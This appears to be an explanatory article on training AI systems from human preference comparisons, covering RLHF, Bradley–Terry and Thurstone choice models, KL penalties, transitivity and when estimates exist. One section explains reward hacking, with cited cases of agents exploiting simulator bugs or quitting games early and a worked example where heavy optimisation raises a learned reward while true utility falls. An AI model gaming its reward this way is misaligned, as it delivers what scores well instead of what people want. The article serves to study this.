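# Learning from Human Preference Comparisons When the Underlying Utility Is Left Unspecified

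## Comparisons, hidden utilities and reward proxies

Learning from preference comparisons is a family of methods for training a system when nobody can write down exactly what a good output is, but people can tell which of two outputs is better. An evaluator (a person, a group of people or another AI model) picks one of two outputs, and an algorithm uses many such choices to adjust the system so that it produces more of what evaluators favour. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers have applied to robot control, games and image generation, and which became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages in training current language models, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and directly rewarding correct answers where a program can check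 the result. Developers use comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and style.

Comparisons are useful because they are easy for evaluators to make. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that a person cannot meaningfully score a paragraph of text but can reliably say that one response is better than another. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, adds that judging is far easier than writing, using as an example two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model. A reader can choose between them even though no marking scheme settles which is better. However, a single choice carries very little information because it shows which response the reader preferred but not by how much.

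### The basic equation

To extract more than a tally of wins, researchers suppose that the picks reflect a hidden quantity. Each option x has a utility u(x), a number that measures how good x is to the evaluator. Nobody observes this number, and the evaluator could not report it if asked. The evaluator tends to pick the option with the higher utility but sometimes picks the other, and the standard model ties the two together in one line:

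P(a preferred to b) = F(u(a) − u(b))

Here the link function F is an increasing function that turns a difference in utility into a probability. One can derive it from random noise in the evaluator's judgement. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, state the usual conditions: F(0) = 1/2, so two equally good options are equally likely to be chosen, and F(−d) = 1 − F(d), so swapping the two options swaps their probabilities. The most common choice is the logistic curve, F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. This model is popular more because of its results than because of arguments for it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call it a common and successful practice, and add that it remains unclear why it suits comparisons between model responses.

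Suppose three answers to the same question, A, B and C, have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and F is logistic. The gap between A and B is 0.5, and F(0.5) is about 0.62, so A beats B in about 62% of comparisons. B beats C equally often because the gap is the same. The gap between A and C is 1, so A wins about 73% of the time, and the evaluator picks the worst answer over the best in the other 27%. Doubling the gap raises the better answer's advantage over a coin toss from 12 percentage points to only 23, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. With a gap of 5, the better answer wins about 99% of the time.

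What counts as an option depends on the application. For a language model, it is an answer to a prompt, and the evaluator always compares answers to the same prompt. For a robot, it is usually a trajectory, meaning a sequence of situations and actions, and its utility is the total reward collected. Zhang and Ying have the evaluator compare whole batches of trajectories, so F acts on the difference between the two batch averages.

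The equation makes three assumptions. First, only the difference in utility matters, so two poems and two arithmetic solutions with the same gap must produce the same rate of mistakes, even if poems are much harder to judge. Second, there is a single utility, so the equation treats one wavering evaluator who picks A 62% of the time the same as a crowd in which 62 people out of 100 firmly prefer A. Third, the utility stays fixed while the data are collected, though according to Lambert's lecture, preferences drift during labelling, change with the framing of the question and may be circular when the options are complex. People still use the model, but a good fit to the picks does not prove that a stable utility produced them.

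### Policies, reference policies and KL divergence

The system being trained is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. When A, B and C are the only possible answers, a policy is three probabilities that add up to one.

Training rarely starts from nothing. Developers begin with a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions, and they keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy, to measure how far training has moved the new one. The measure is the KL divergence. For each output, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its reference probability, and then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

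KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy and the sum runs over all outputs y. If the two policies are identical, the result is zero. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C one third each. A new policy that always answers A has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10, while one that answers A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time has moved only about 0.07.

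The measure is asymmetric in a useful way. It grows large when the new policy puts substantial probability on outputs that the reference policy considers very unlikely, and it becomes infinite if the reference policy gives them zero probability. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so engineers sample answers from the new policy and average the difference between the two log-probabilities. According to the regularisation chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a penalty of this kind appears in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

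### The usual procedure: fit a reward model, then optimise it

The usual way to get from comparisons to a better policy has two steps. In the first, engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one score r. They choose its parameters to make the observed picks as probable as possible under the equation above, with r in place of u, which means pushing up F(r(winner) − r(loser)) for each comparison. With logistic F and plenty of data on the three answers, a win rate of 62% corresponds to log-odds of 0.5 and a win rate of 73% to log-odds of 1, so the fitted scores end up 0.5 and 1 apart, as the utilities are.

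In the second step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to maximise

average r − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

where λ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: multiply each reference probability by e^(r/λ) and rescale so that the total is one. Starting from one third each and taking λ = 0.5, the three answers come out at 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C, with a divergence of 0.27. A smaller λ would concentrate the policy further on A.

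Methods differ in how they combine the two steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the evaluator compares new pairs drawn from the agent's latest behaviour, the answers update the reward model, and the agent resumes training on the updated scores. In the standard recipe for language models, as Rawat describes it, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains.

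Kaufmann and colleagues list practical advantages of splitting the work: the first step is plain supervised learning, engineers can test the reward model by itself, and the policy can practise on behaviour that no evaluator has labelled. They also point out that the reward model is trained to predict evaluators' choices but used to steer a policy, and a model that predicts those choices well can still produce a poor policy. Zhang and Ying add that reward models tend to suffer from thin coverage of possible behaviour and from overfitting, and that there is no ground truth to check them against. These problems partly motivate methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

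### Two things that go by the name of reward proxy

Zhang and Ying write that researchers proposed RLHF to avoid reward proxies, but Rawat calls the function that RLHF learns a "proxy reward function", and Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". These claims seem to contradict each other because the writers use the word "proxy" differently. A reward proxy is any explicit function that an algorithm maximises in place of the latent utility, and such a function can come from two sources.

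A designer can write a reward function by hand. This was the normal way to set up reinforcement learning before learning from comparisons became common, and it works when success is easy to measure. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what the reward should be for a household robot or a car in a busy city, where success is not easy to measure. In such cases, the designer writes down something measurable that usually accompanies success, and the agent pursues that instead. Zhang and Ying mean this kind of proxy when they say that RLHF does without one.

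Alternatively, an algorithm can learn the reward function from comparisons, producing the reward model of the two-step procedure. This removes the designer's guesswork but introduces different errors, from sparse data, noisy choices and the limits of the network. These errors are harder to find than those in a hand-written reward, which is short enough to read, because they are spread across millions of parameters. Engineers usually discover them through the behaviour they produce.

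Both kinds of reward proxy are open to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score on the proxy through behaviour that the evaluator does not want. This requires only that the proxy and the utility differ somewhere, and that optimisation is strong enough to find behaviour for which they differ. For hand-written rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that exploit faults in a physics simulator and agents that leave a game early to escape negative rewards.

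A fourth answer, D, makes the mechanism easiest to see for a learned reward. Suppose D has a true utility of −1 and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, with A, B and C sharing the rest equally. No evaluator has compared D with anything, and the reward model happens to score it at 1.4, above A. The table shows the effect of the second step.

| Policy | Share of D | Average learned reward | Average true utility |
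|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Optimised with λ = 0.5 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Optimised with λ = 0.1 | 62% | 1.25 | −0.24 |

Moderate optimisation helps, because the reward model is right about A, B and C and the penalty keeps D rare. Strong optimisation raises the learned reward further but leaves the evaluator worse off than before training. The KL penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reference policy already gave often, where comparisons are also likely to exist, but it does not correct the mistake about D. This is a reason to use the penalty, but it does not guarantee a good result, since a reward model can also be wrong about common answers.

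Even a perfect reward model would recover only the utility behind the evaluator's choices, which may differ from the true objective. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the field tacitly assumes both lead to the same best policy.

### Three degrees of leaving the utility unspecified

All methods for learning from comparisons leave the utility unspecified, but they differ in how much else they assume. Dropping an assumption prevents the errors it would cause if it were false, but also gives up any improvement in results it might have brought.

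In the mildest position, the values of the utility are unknown but the link function F is known. Conventional reward modelling and the most popular methods of direct policy fitting both belong here. The logistic link converts the 62% and 73% in the three-answer example into gaps of 0.5 and 1, but these gaps are only as good as the choice of link. With the normal curve, the same percentages would have given gaps of about 0.31 and 0.62.

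A more cautious approach treats both the utility values and the link function F as unknown. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) allows F to be any cumulative distribution function, meaning any curve that rises from 0 to 1 without falling. Zhang and Ying require somewhat more, namely a strictly increasing, symmetric curve that is smooth and has a positive slope at zero. In both cases, a utility still exists, and the chance of winning still depends only on the difference between two utilities. With F unknown, a 73% chance of winning still indicates a larger utility gap than a 62% chance, but neither figure gives the size of the gap.

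A related problem in Rawat's survey, where a seller learns about demand only from whether each customer buys at the posted price, gives some idea of how much this ignorance can hurt learning. Xu and Wang showed in 2021 that a seller who knows the distribution of the noise in customers' valuations can keep the total loss from learning growing with the logarithm of the number of customers. If even the variance of that noise is unknown, the loss grows at least with the square root, which is much faster. These rates do not carry over to policy training, but in both problems the learner has to infer amounts from yes-or-no answers.

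Some methods assume only an ordering, with no utility. They use an evaluator's judgment of which of two points is better and nothing else. In the three-answer example, they assume that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not that A is twice as far from C as from B. Some researchers do not assume even a consistent ordering. If evaluators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no consistent ordering exists, and no assignment of utilities can reproduce the pattern, since u(A) would have to exceed itself. Rawat describes a group of methods that accept such cycles and treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that wins the comparison.

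## From utility to choice probability: the noise models

An evaluator who compares A with B 100 times might pick A only 62 times, and the link function F describes this inconsistency. Most explanations of F are random utility models, in which the evaluator adds random noise to each option's utility at every comparison and picks the option with the larger sum. The distribution of the noise determines F. The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived without noise, from a rule about choice probabilities. Weaker models keep only part of the pattern that a link function produces and don't specify a formula.

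### Normal noise and the probit link

In 1927, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a model of this kind for judgements of weights, grey tones, handwriting and children's drawings. He noted that one observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. Each specimen therefore has a typical value on the scale, which corresponds to its utility, and a spread σ around that value. The observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. If the two impressions are jointly normal, their difference follows a normal curve too, and

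P(a preferred to b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / s), where s² = σ_a² + σ_b² − 2rσ_aσ_b

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, s is the spread of the difference, and r is the correlation between the two errors. Statisticians call this link function the probit.

The full formula has too many unknowns to be usable. With n specimens, an experimenter observes n(n − 1)/2 proportions, one per pair. If every pair has its own r, there are always more unknowns than proportions. Thurstone therefore simplified the formula in stages. Using a single r for all pairs leaves 2n − 1 unknowns, so five specimens are enough, since they give ten proportions for nine unknowns. His simplest version, Case V, sets r to zero and gives every specimen the same spread. With that spread as the unit of measurement, the link becomes Φ((u(a) − u(b))/√2). Many later authors instead set the variance of the difference to one, which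 removes the √2 and changes only the unit of utility.

Setting r to zero ignores two effects that Thurstone described. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. An unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. He judged this contrast effect slight for complex material such as handwriting, and thought it should be safe to assume that r is zero there.

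For a single observer, Thurstone regarded the normal curve as a definition, because the scale has no units of its own and can always be spaced so that the impressions of one specimen form a normal curve. Whether the same spacing produces normal curves for all the other specimens is an empirical question. For a group of judges, normality is a real assumption, which Thurstone considered safe unless the group is "split in some curious way".

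The formula also shows that choices measure a utility gap only relative to the noise. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the example of two corrections, one removing an obvious spelling error and the other replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Evaluators would choose the corrected text nearly every time in both cases, so a model fitted to their choices would treat the two improvements as equally large.

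### Gumbel noise and the logistic link

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Zermelo gave each competitor a positive playing strength γ and made the chance of winning proportional to that strength, so a beats b with probability γ_a/(γ_a + γ_b). Setting u = log γ turns this into the logistic function of u(a) − u(b).

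A random utility model gives the same curve if its noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its density is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and statisticians use the distribution to describe the largest of many random draws. If each option receives independent Gumbel noise, option a wins whenever the noise on b is smaller than d plus the noise on a, where d = u(a) − u(b).

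1. Hold the noise on a at some value x. The probability that the noise on b is below x + d is exp(−e^(−(x+d))), which equals exp(−e^(−d) · e^(−x)).
2. Multiply by the density of the noise on a, which is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)), and integrate over all x. The two exponentials combine, giving P = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−(1 + e^(−d)) e^(−x)) dx.
3. Substitute t = e^(−x). The factor e^(−x) dx becomes dt, up to a sign that the reversed limits absorb, and t runs from zero to infinity. This leaves P = ∫ exp(−(1 + e^(−d)) t) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

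The result is the logistic function of d. With more than two options, step 1 contributes one factor for each rival, and the same substitution gives

P(a chosen from a menu) = e^(u(a)) / Σ e^(u(j))

where the sum runs over every option j on the menu. With normal noise, the corresponding integral has no simple closed form for three or more options, which is a practical reason to prefer Gumbel noise. The price is that the errors must be independent. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of lecture slides, points out that the logistic models cannot represent correlated noise and that a joint normal distribution can.

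However, using the Bradley–Terry model does not require assuming Gumbel noise. Fang and colleagues cite a result that, among all sets of pairwise probabilities that give each option the same average score, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the highest total entropy, so they add the least structure beyond those averages. Lambert makes a more modest case for the model, which is standard in reward modelling, calling it a useful approximation that often works well.

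### Luce's choice axiom and rankings

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom that implies the Bradley–Terry model without any assumption about noise. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing a over b do not depend on which other options are available. If a diner is twice as likely to order soup as salad from a short menu, the ratio must stay at two to one on a longer menu.

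To derive the model, suppose every option has some chance of being chosen, and pick any option c as a reference. Let w(x) be the odds of x against c on the full menu. Dividing w(a) by w(b) gives the odds of a against b. By the axiom, these odds stay the same when a and b are the only options, so a beats b with probability w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)). This is Zermelo's formula with w as the strength, and the utility is log w. Luce therefore derives a utility instead of assuming one as Thurstone does.

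The axiom also gives a model of complete rankings, known as Plackett–Luce. The evaluator chooses the best option from the whole menu, then the best of those remaining, and so on until one is left. The same formula gives the choice probabilities at each stage. For the answers A, B and C with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, the chance of choosing A from all three is e/(e + e^0.5 + 1), or about 0.51. The chance of then choosing B over C is 0.62. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32.

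| Order, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.32 |
| B, A, C | 0.22 |
| A, C, B | 0.19 |
| C, A, B | 0.12 |
| B, C, A | 0.08 |
| C, B, A | 0.07 |

Even the most likely order appears in less than a third of rankings. The three orders that place A above B have a total probability of 62%, the same as A's chance of being chosen over B in a direct comparison, so an engineer can combine rankings and pairwise choices in one dataset without changing the utilities. Fang and colleagues credit Yellott (1977) with showing that adding independent Gumbel noise to the utilities and sorting the sums produces the same ranking probabilities.

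### How much the choice of curve matters

The logistic and probit curves appear to give quite different choice probabilities for the same gap in utility. The probit probabilities in the middle column of the table assume that the noise in the utility difference has a variance of one. Those in the last column are calculated by dividing the gap by 1.7 before applying the normal curve.

| Utility gap | Logistic | Probit, unit variance | Probit, gap divided by 1.7 |
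|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 | over 0.999 | 0.998 |

Most of the disagreement between the logistic and probit models comes from their units. The logistic model's noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81, against 1 for the unit-variance probit, so a utility gap of 1 is a smaller advantage on the logistic scale. Dividing logistic utility gaps by 1.7 brings the two curves within one percentage point of each other everywhere. It would then take thousands of comparisons between evenly matched options to tell the curves apart.

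The tails still differ in relative terms. At a gap of 5, the logistic curve predicts about seven upsets in 1,000 comparisons and the rescaled normal curve about two. At a gap of 8, the figures are roughly 335 in a million and one in a million. Each extra unit of utility divides the logistic upset rate by about 2.7, while the normal rate falls by a growing factor. If an evaluator clicks the wrong button on a pair with a gap of 8, the mistake therefore pulls the two scores together much more strongly in the probit model, where its probability is almost zero, than in the logistic model.

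In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) simulated choices from a Bradley–Terry model with modest utility gaps and found that Thurstone's model, fitted to those choices, predicted the probabilities well. They suggest that this is because the gaps fell in the range where both models' curves are almost straight.

### Odds multiply along a chain

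The Bradley–Terry model predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If a beats b 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If b also beats c 80% of the time, the model puts the odds of a against c at 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, so a should win 94% of the time. Thurstone's Case V predicts 95% from the same figures. An experimenter who observes 80% or 99% in a large sample can reject both models, but would struggle to choose between them because their predictions are so close.

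These predictions are strict because the model has so few free parameters. As Fang and colleagues explain, n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and Bradley–Terry generates all of them from n − 1 free utilities. For 129 options, 128 utilities determine 8,256 probabilities.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the product rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers from two language models. The votes covered 129 models and were cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For each pair of models, the study compared the odds in direct contests with the odds implied by results against shared opponents. The rule held very well for unrelated models. A regression of direct log-odds on implied log-odds had a slope of 0.99, where the rule predicts 1.

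The rule failed for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across all the votes, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the fitted scores predicted, enough to raise a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory.

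The correlation r, which Case V sets to zero, may explain this. Two versions of one model tend to share their quirks, so a voter who overrates one probably overrates the other. These shared errors cancel in the comparison, which shrinks the spread s and makes the result more lopsided for the same utility gap. If errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to an r of 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues avoided Thurstone's problem of too many unknowns by sorting pairs into families before looking at any votes, so they needed only one multiplier for each kind of relationship. They acknowledge that differences among voters could produce the same pattern.

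The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The multiplier for versions drops to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties, and a smaller set of votes from 2025 gives 1.24. Correcting for family relationships barely changes the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. It is unclear how far the finding applies to reward models, because they score individual answers, while the leaderboard scores each model's average over many prompts. Two answers sampled from one policy are also near-copies, and Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs in an older set of human judgements on summaries. The effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

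### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's axiom is a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change how two others compare. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example involving two recordings of the same piece of music.

Suppose a listener in a record shop is equally likely to choose a string quartet or a symphony. The shop then adds a second recording of the symphony, which the listener likes just as much as the first. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the quartet and the first symphony recording stay at one to one. By symmetry, each of the three recordings has a one-in-three chance, so the quartet's share falls from a half to a third. More plausibly, the listener still chooses the quartet half the time and splits the other half between the two symphony recordings.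 The odds of the quartet against the first symphony recording would then be two to one, which violates the axiom. Economists usually retell this example with a car, a red bus and a blue bus.

Random utility explains this failure the same way it explains the Arena results. The listener's mood for symphonies raises or lowers the utility of both recordings together, but the Gumbel derivation gives each recording independent noise, as if they were unrelated works.

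The objection concerns choices among three or more options because the axiom compares the odds between two options on different menus. When evaluators only ever see two answers at a time, a given pair appears on only one menu. Pairwise votes can test whether the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, but they cannot show whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles. The problem arises when evaluators pick the best of several answers, or when engineers fit Plackett–Luce to rankings.

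To test the effect, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge answers to 200 prompts. Each menu contained an answer, a rival answer from an unrelated model and a third option, which came from either a sibling of the first model or another unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, changing the third option should not affect the odds between the first two answers. With choices pooled across prompts, the sibling raised the rival's odds by about 10%, a shift of 0.10 in log-odds with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. In Debreu's example the odds double, a shift of 0.69, so the measured effect is about a seventh as large.

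Pooling across prompts may account for part of even this small shift. If siblings do well on the same prompts, the combined odds can depend on the third option even when the choices on each prompt obey the axiom. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 and could have been zero, though it was clear for two of the four judges. In a separate dataset of human ratings, only one pair of sibling models showed a clear shift. Debreu's objection is right in principle, but these results suggest that the problem it identifies may cause only modest errors for ordinary menus of chatbot answers.

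### Weaker assumptions about the probabilities

A researcher who keeps the utility but assumes only that F is increasing can no longer rely on the product rule. If a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, the researcher can conclude only that a beats c more than 80% of the time.

A constant error rate is an extreme case in which the size of the utility gap has no effect on how often the better option wins. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues had the better option win 90% of comparisons. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A then beats C only 90% of the time, where Bradley–Terry would predict 99% from the other two win rates. This could describe an evaluator who always knows which answer is better but clicks the wrong button one time in ten. Such choices show the order of the options but not how far apart they are.

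Other models place conditions directly on the choice probabilities, without specifying a utility or a link. Strong stochastic transitivity requires an ordering of the options such that, if a ranks above b, then a beats any third option at least as often as b does. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity lies between them. Under the same premises as the weak version, it requires the probability that a beats c to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. The table shows what each assumption implies about how often a beats c.

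| Assumption | Given 80% and 80% | Given 80% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 94% | 90% |
| Thurstone, Case V | 95% | 91% |
| Increasing link of unknown shape | more than 80% | more than 80% |
| Constant error rate | 80% | impossible |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 80% | at least 80% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 80% | at least 70% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |

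With three options, strong transitivity and an unknown link look almost the same. Shah and colleagues show the difference with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel and rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further, and otherwise judges by comfort, with some noise. Judged on comfort, car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons, car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, and car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5%. Car 2 always beats car 4 because it goes 12 kilometres further.

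No combination of utility and link function can produce these figures. Since 75% is more than 62.5%, u(1) − u(2) must exceed u(3) − u(4). Adding u(2) − u(3) to both sides gives u(1) − u(3) > u(2) − u(4), so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 only 87.5% of the time, while car 2 always beats car 4. The pattern is still strongly transitive, and the buyer is not behaving strangely. The model fails because the buyer compares cars on two criteria and the model gives each car a single number.

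Laboratory evidence also favours the weaker condition. Shah and colleagues quote Ballinger and co-authors, who experimentally rejected every specific curve they tried but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". Strong transitivity is still a substantive assumption, because random utility alone does not guarantee even weak transitivity. Correlated noise can make majority choices form a cycle.

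### What the generality costs

Dropping the formula and assuming only strong transitivity requires little extra data. Shah and colleagues studied the case of n options with one noisy comparison of every pair, measuring error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities. When the link is known and suitably smooth, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, the error of ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under strong transitivity alone, the best possible method has an error of at most order log²(n)/n.

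The method that reaches this rate searches for the ordering and the probabilities that best fit the results, and n options have n! possible orderings. Shah and colleagues suspected that no efficient algorithm could carry out the search. They also analysed a fast alternative, singular value thresholding, which treats the results as a matrix and keeps only its strongest components. Its error falls only as 1/√n, and they proved that it cannot guarantee a faster rate across all strongly transitive patterns. With 10,000 options, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about 0.01 instead of 0.0001. If every pair has a clear favourite, a different method nearly reaches the faster rate in polynomial time, but they considered it too slow to run at any reasonable size.

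Assuming the wrong formula for choice probabilities matters more with more data. When the true probabilities came from a constant error rate, the error of the fitted Thurstone model stopped falling as the number of options grew, while the error of singular value thresholding kept falling. A researcher with little data may still prefer the formula, since a small bias can do less harm than a noisy estimate.

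Shah and colleagues proved that when strong transitivity is relaxed to moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error of any method stays above a fixed level however large n becomes, almost as if the researcher had assumed nothing. They constructed a case in which some pairs are known to be even and at least n²/8 others can have any probability from 50% to 100%. Neither condition links these free probabilities to one another, so the only evidence about each is a single noisy choice. Comparing each pair many times would solve this, but is feasible only for a short list of options. Researchers who want to give up transitivity therefore need to assume some other structure. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), for instance, assumes that the table of probabilities is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of it.

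All these rates apply to a fixed list of options, each compared with many others. A language model keeps producing new answers that nobody has compared with anything, so a table of past results has no entry for them. A reward model can score a new answer because, as Fang and colleagues describe, it treats utility as one function of the prompt and the answer, shared across all comparisons. Stochastic transitivity alone does not provide such a function. Kallus leaves the link function unknown but keeps a utility, as do Zhang and Ying.

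## What comparisons reveal about the hidden utility

Researchers benefit from assuming a utility only to the extent that the evaluator's choices determine it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it exactly. Comparisons identify only some features of a utility, and which ones they identify depends mainly on what the researcher knows about the link function F.

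### A known link determines differences

Suppose the researcher knows F and it is strictly increasing. As the number of comparisons between a and b grows, a's share of wins approaches the true probability p, and inverting F gives the utility gap, u(a) − u(b) = F⁻¹(p). For the logistic curve, this is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

Comparisons do not reveal the level of the utility. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce the same choices as 101, 100.5 and 100, because the extra 100 cancels in every difference. Researchers therefore set the level by convention. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, make the utilities sum to zero. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, works with the strengths γ = e^u and makes those sum to one. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022)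 allows any rule that sets a weighted sum of the utilities to zero, as long as the weights do not sum to zero. This condition permits u(C) = 0 but excludes u(A) − u(B) = 0, which cannot set the level because adding 100 to both utilities leaves their difference unchanged.

Evaluators of a language model only compare answers to the same prompt, so the utility has a separate unknown constant for each prompt. A reward model could add 10 to its score for every answer to one prompt, and nothing for another, without changing the probability it assigns to any recorded choice. A score of 3 for a chemistry answer and 1 for a poem is therefore no evidence that the chemistry answer is better. These constants do no harm when a policy trains against the scores with a KL penalty, because each one multiplies the weight of every answer to its prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities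 are rescaled to sum to one. They do matter if an engineer uses the scores to discard the worst tenth of a dataset that spans many prompts.

### When a finite estimate exists

With a limited number of comparisons, the researcher looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If w_ij is the number of times option i beat option j, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

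ℓ(u) = Σ w_ij log F(u_i − u_j)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison contributes −log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the winner's utility minus the loser's.

Hunter describes an algorithm for this maximisation that goes back to Zermelo. It repeatedly replaces each strength γ_i with W_i / Σ_j [N_ij / (γ_i + γ_j)], where W_i is the option's total number of wins and N_ij is the number of times i was compared with j. No step lowers the likelihood. If the strengths converge, W_i equals Σ_j N_ij γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j), so each option's expected number of wins under the fitted model equals its actual number.

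If one option never loses, the likelihood has no maximum at finite utilities. Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons and C in all ten of theirs, while B beats C in six out of ten. A maximum would require A's expected number of wins to be 20 out of 20, but every finite utility gap leaves some chance of a loss. With a gap of 1 between A and B, the probability that A wins all ten of their comparisons is about 4%. It rises to 62% with a gap of 3, 94% with a gap of 5, and over 99.9% with a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits better, so an algorithm left running would push A's utility towards infinity.

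In 1957, Ford gave the exact condition for avoiding this. A finite and unique estimate exists if and only if, for every split of the options into two non-empty groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from every option to every other. Hunter explains that the condition can fail in two ways. If nobody ever compared the two groups, there is no basis for rating one against the other. If one group won every comparison between them, multiplying all its strengths by two always raises the likelihood, so no finite estimate maximizes it.

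Such a failure need not affect every estimate. In the example, B's record against C still implies a gap of log(6/4), or about 0.41, and only A's position diverges to infinity. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a graph-based procedure for analyzing such data completely, which estimates the probabilities of some outcomes as exactly 0 or 1.

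More comparisons make failure less likely, at a speed that depends on how lopsided the contests are. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves that with n options and at least L comparisons of each pair that meets, a finite estimate exists with probability at least

1 − n(n − 1) · (κ / (1 + κ))^L

provided that the pairs link all the options together. Here κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. For three answers with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, the formula guarantees a probability of about 74% with ten comparisons per pair and about 99% with 20. If the best and worst answers are 5 apart, a 99% guarantee takes about 950 comparisons per pair. The guarantee is cautious because it asks for an upset in every pair, which is more than Ford's condition requires. Bong and Rinaldo give a sharper condition that works for any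 pattern of pairings. It counts evenly matched comparisons for more than lopsided ones, and measures how well the weighted comparisons connect the options.

Preference data for language models often fall far short of Ford's condition. If each prompt has two answers and an evaluator compares them once, every winner is undefeated, and a model that gives each answer its own utility has no finite estimate for any of them. Sharing one function across all prompts helps but does not remove the problem. As Butler and Whelan note, the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, and any such regression has no finite estimate if some setting of its parameters puts every winner above its loser. A network flexible enough to reproduce every recorded choice can keep raising the likelihood by scaling up all its scores. The size of those scores then depends more on when training stopped,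 or on a penalty against large values, than on the evaluators.

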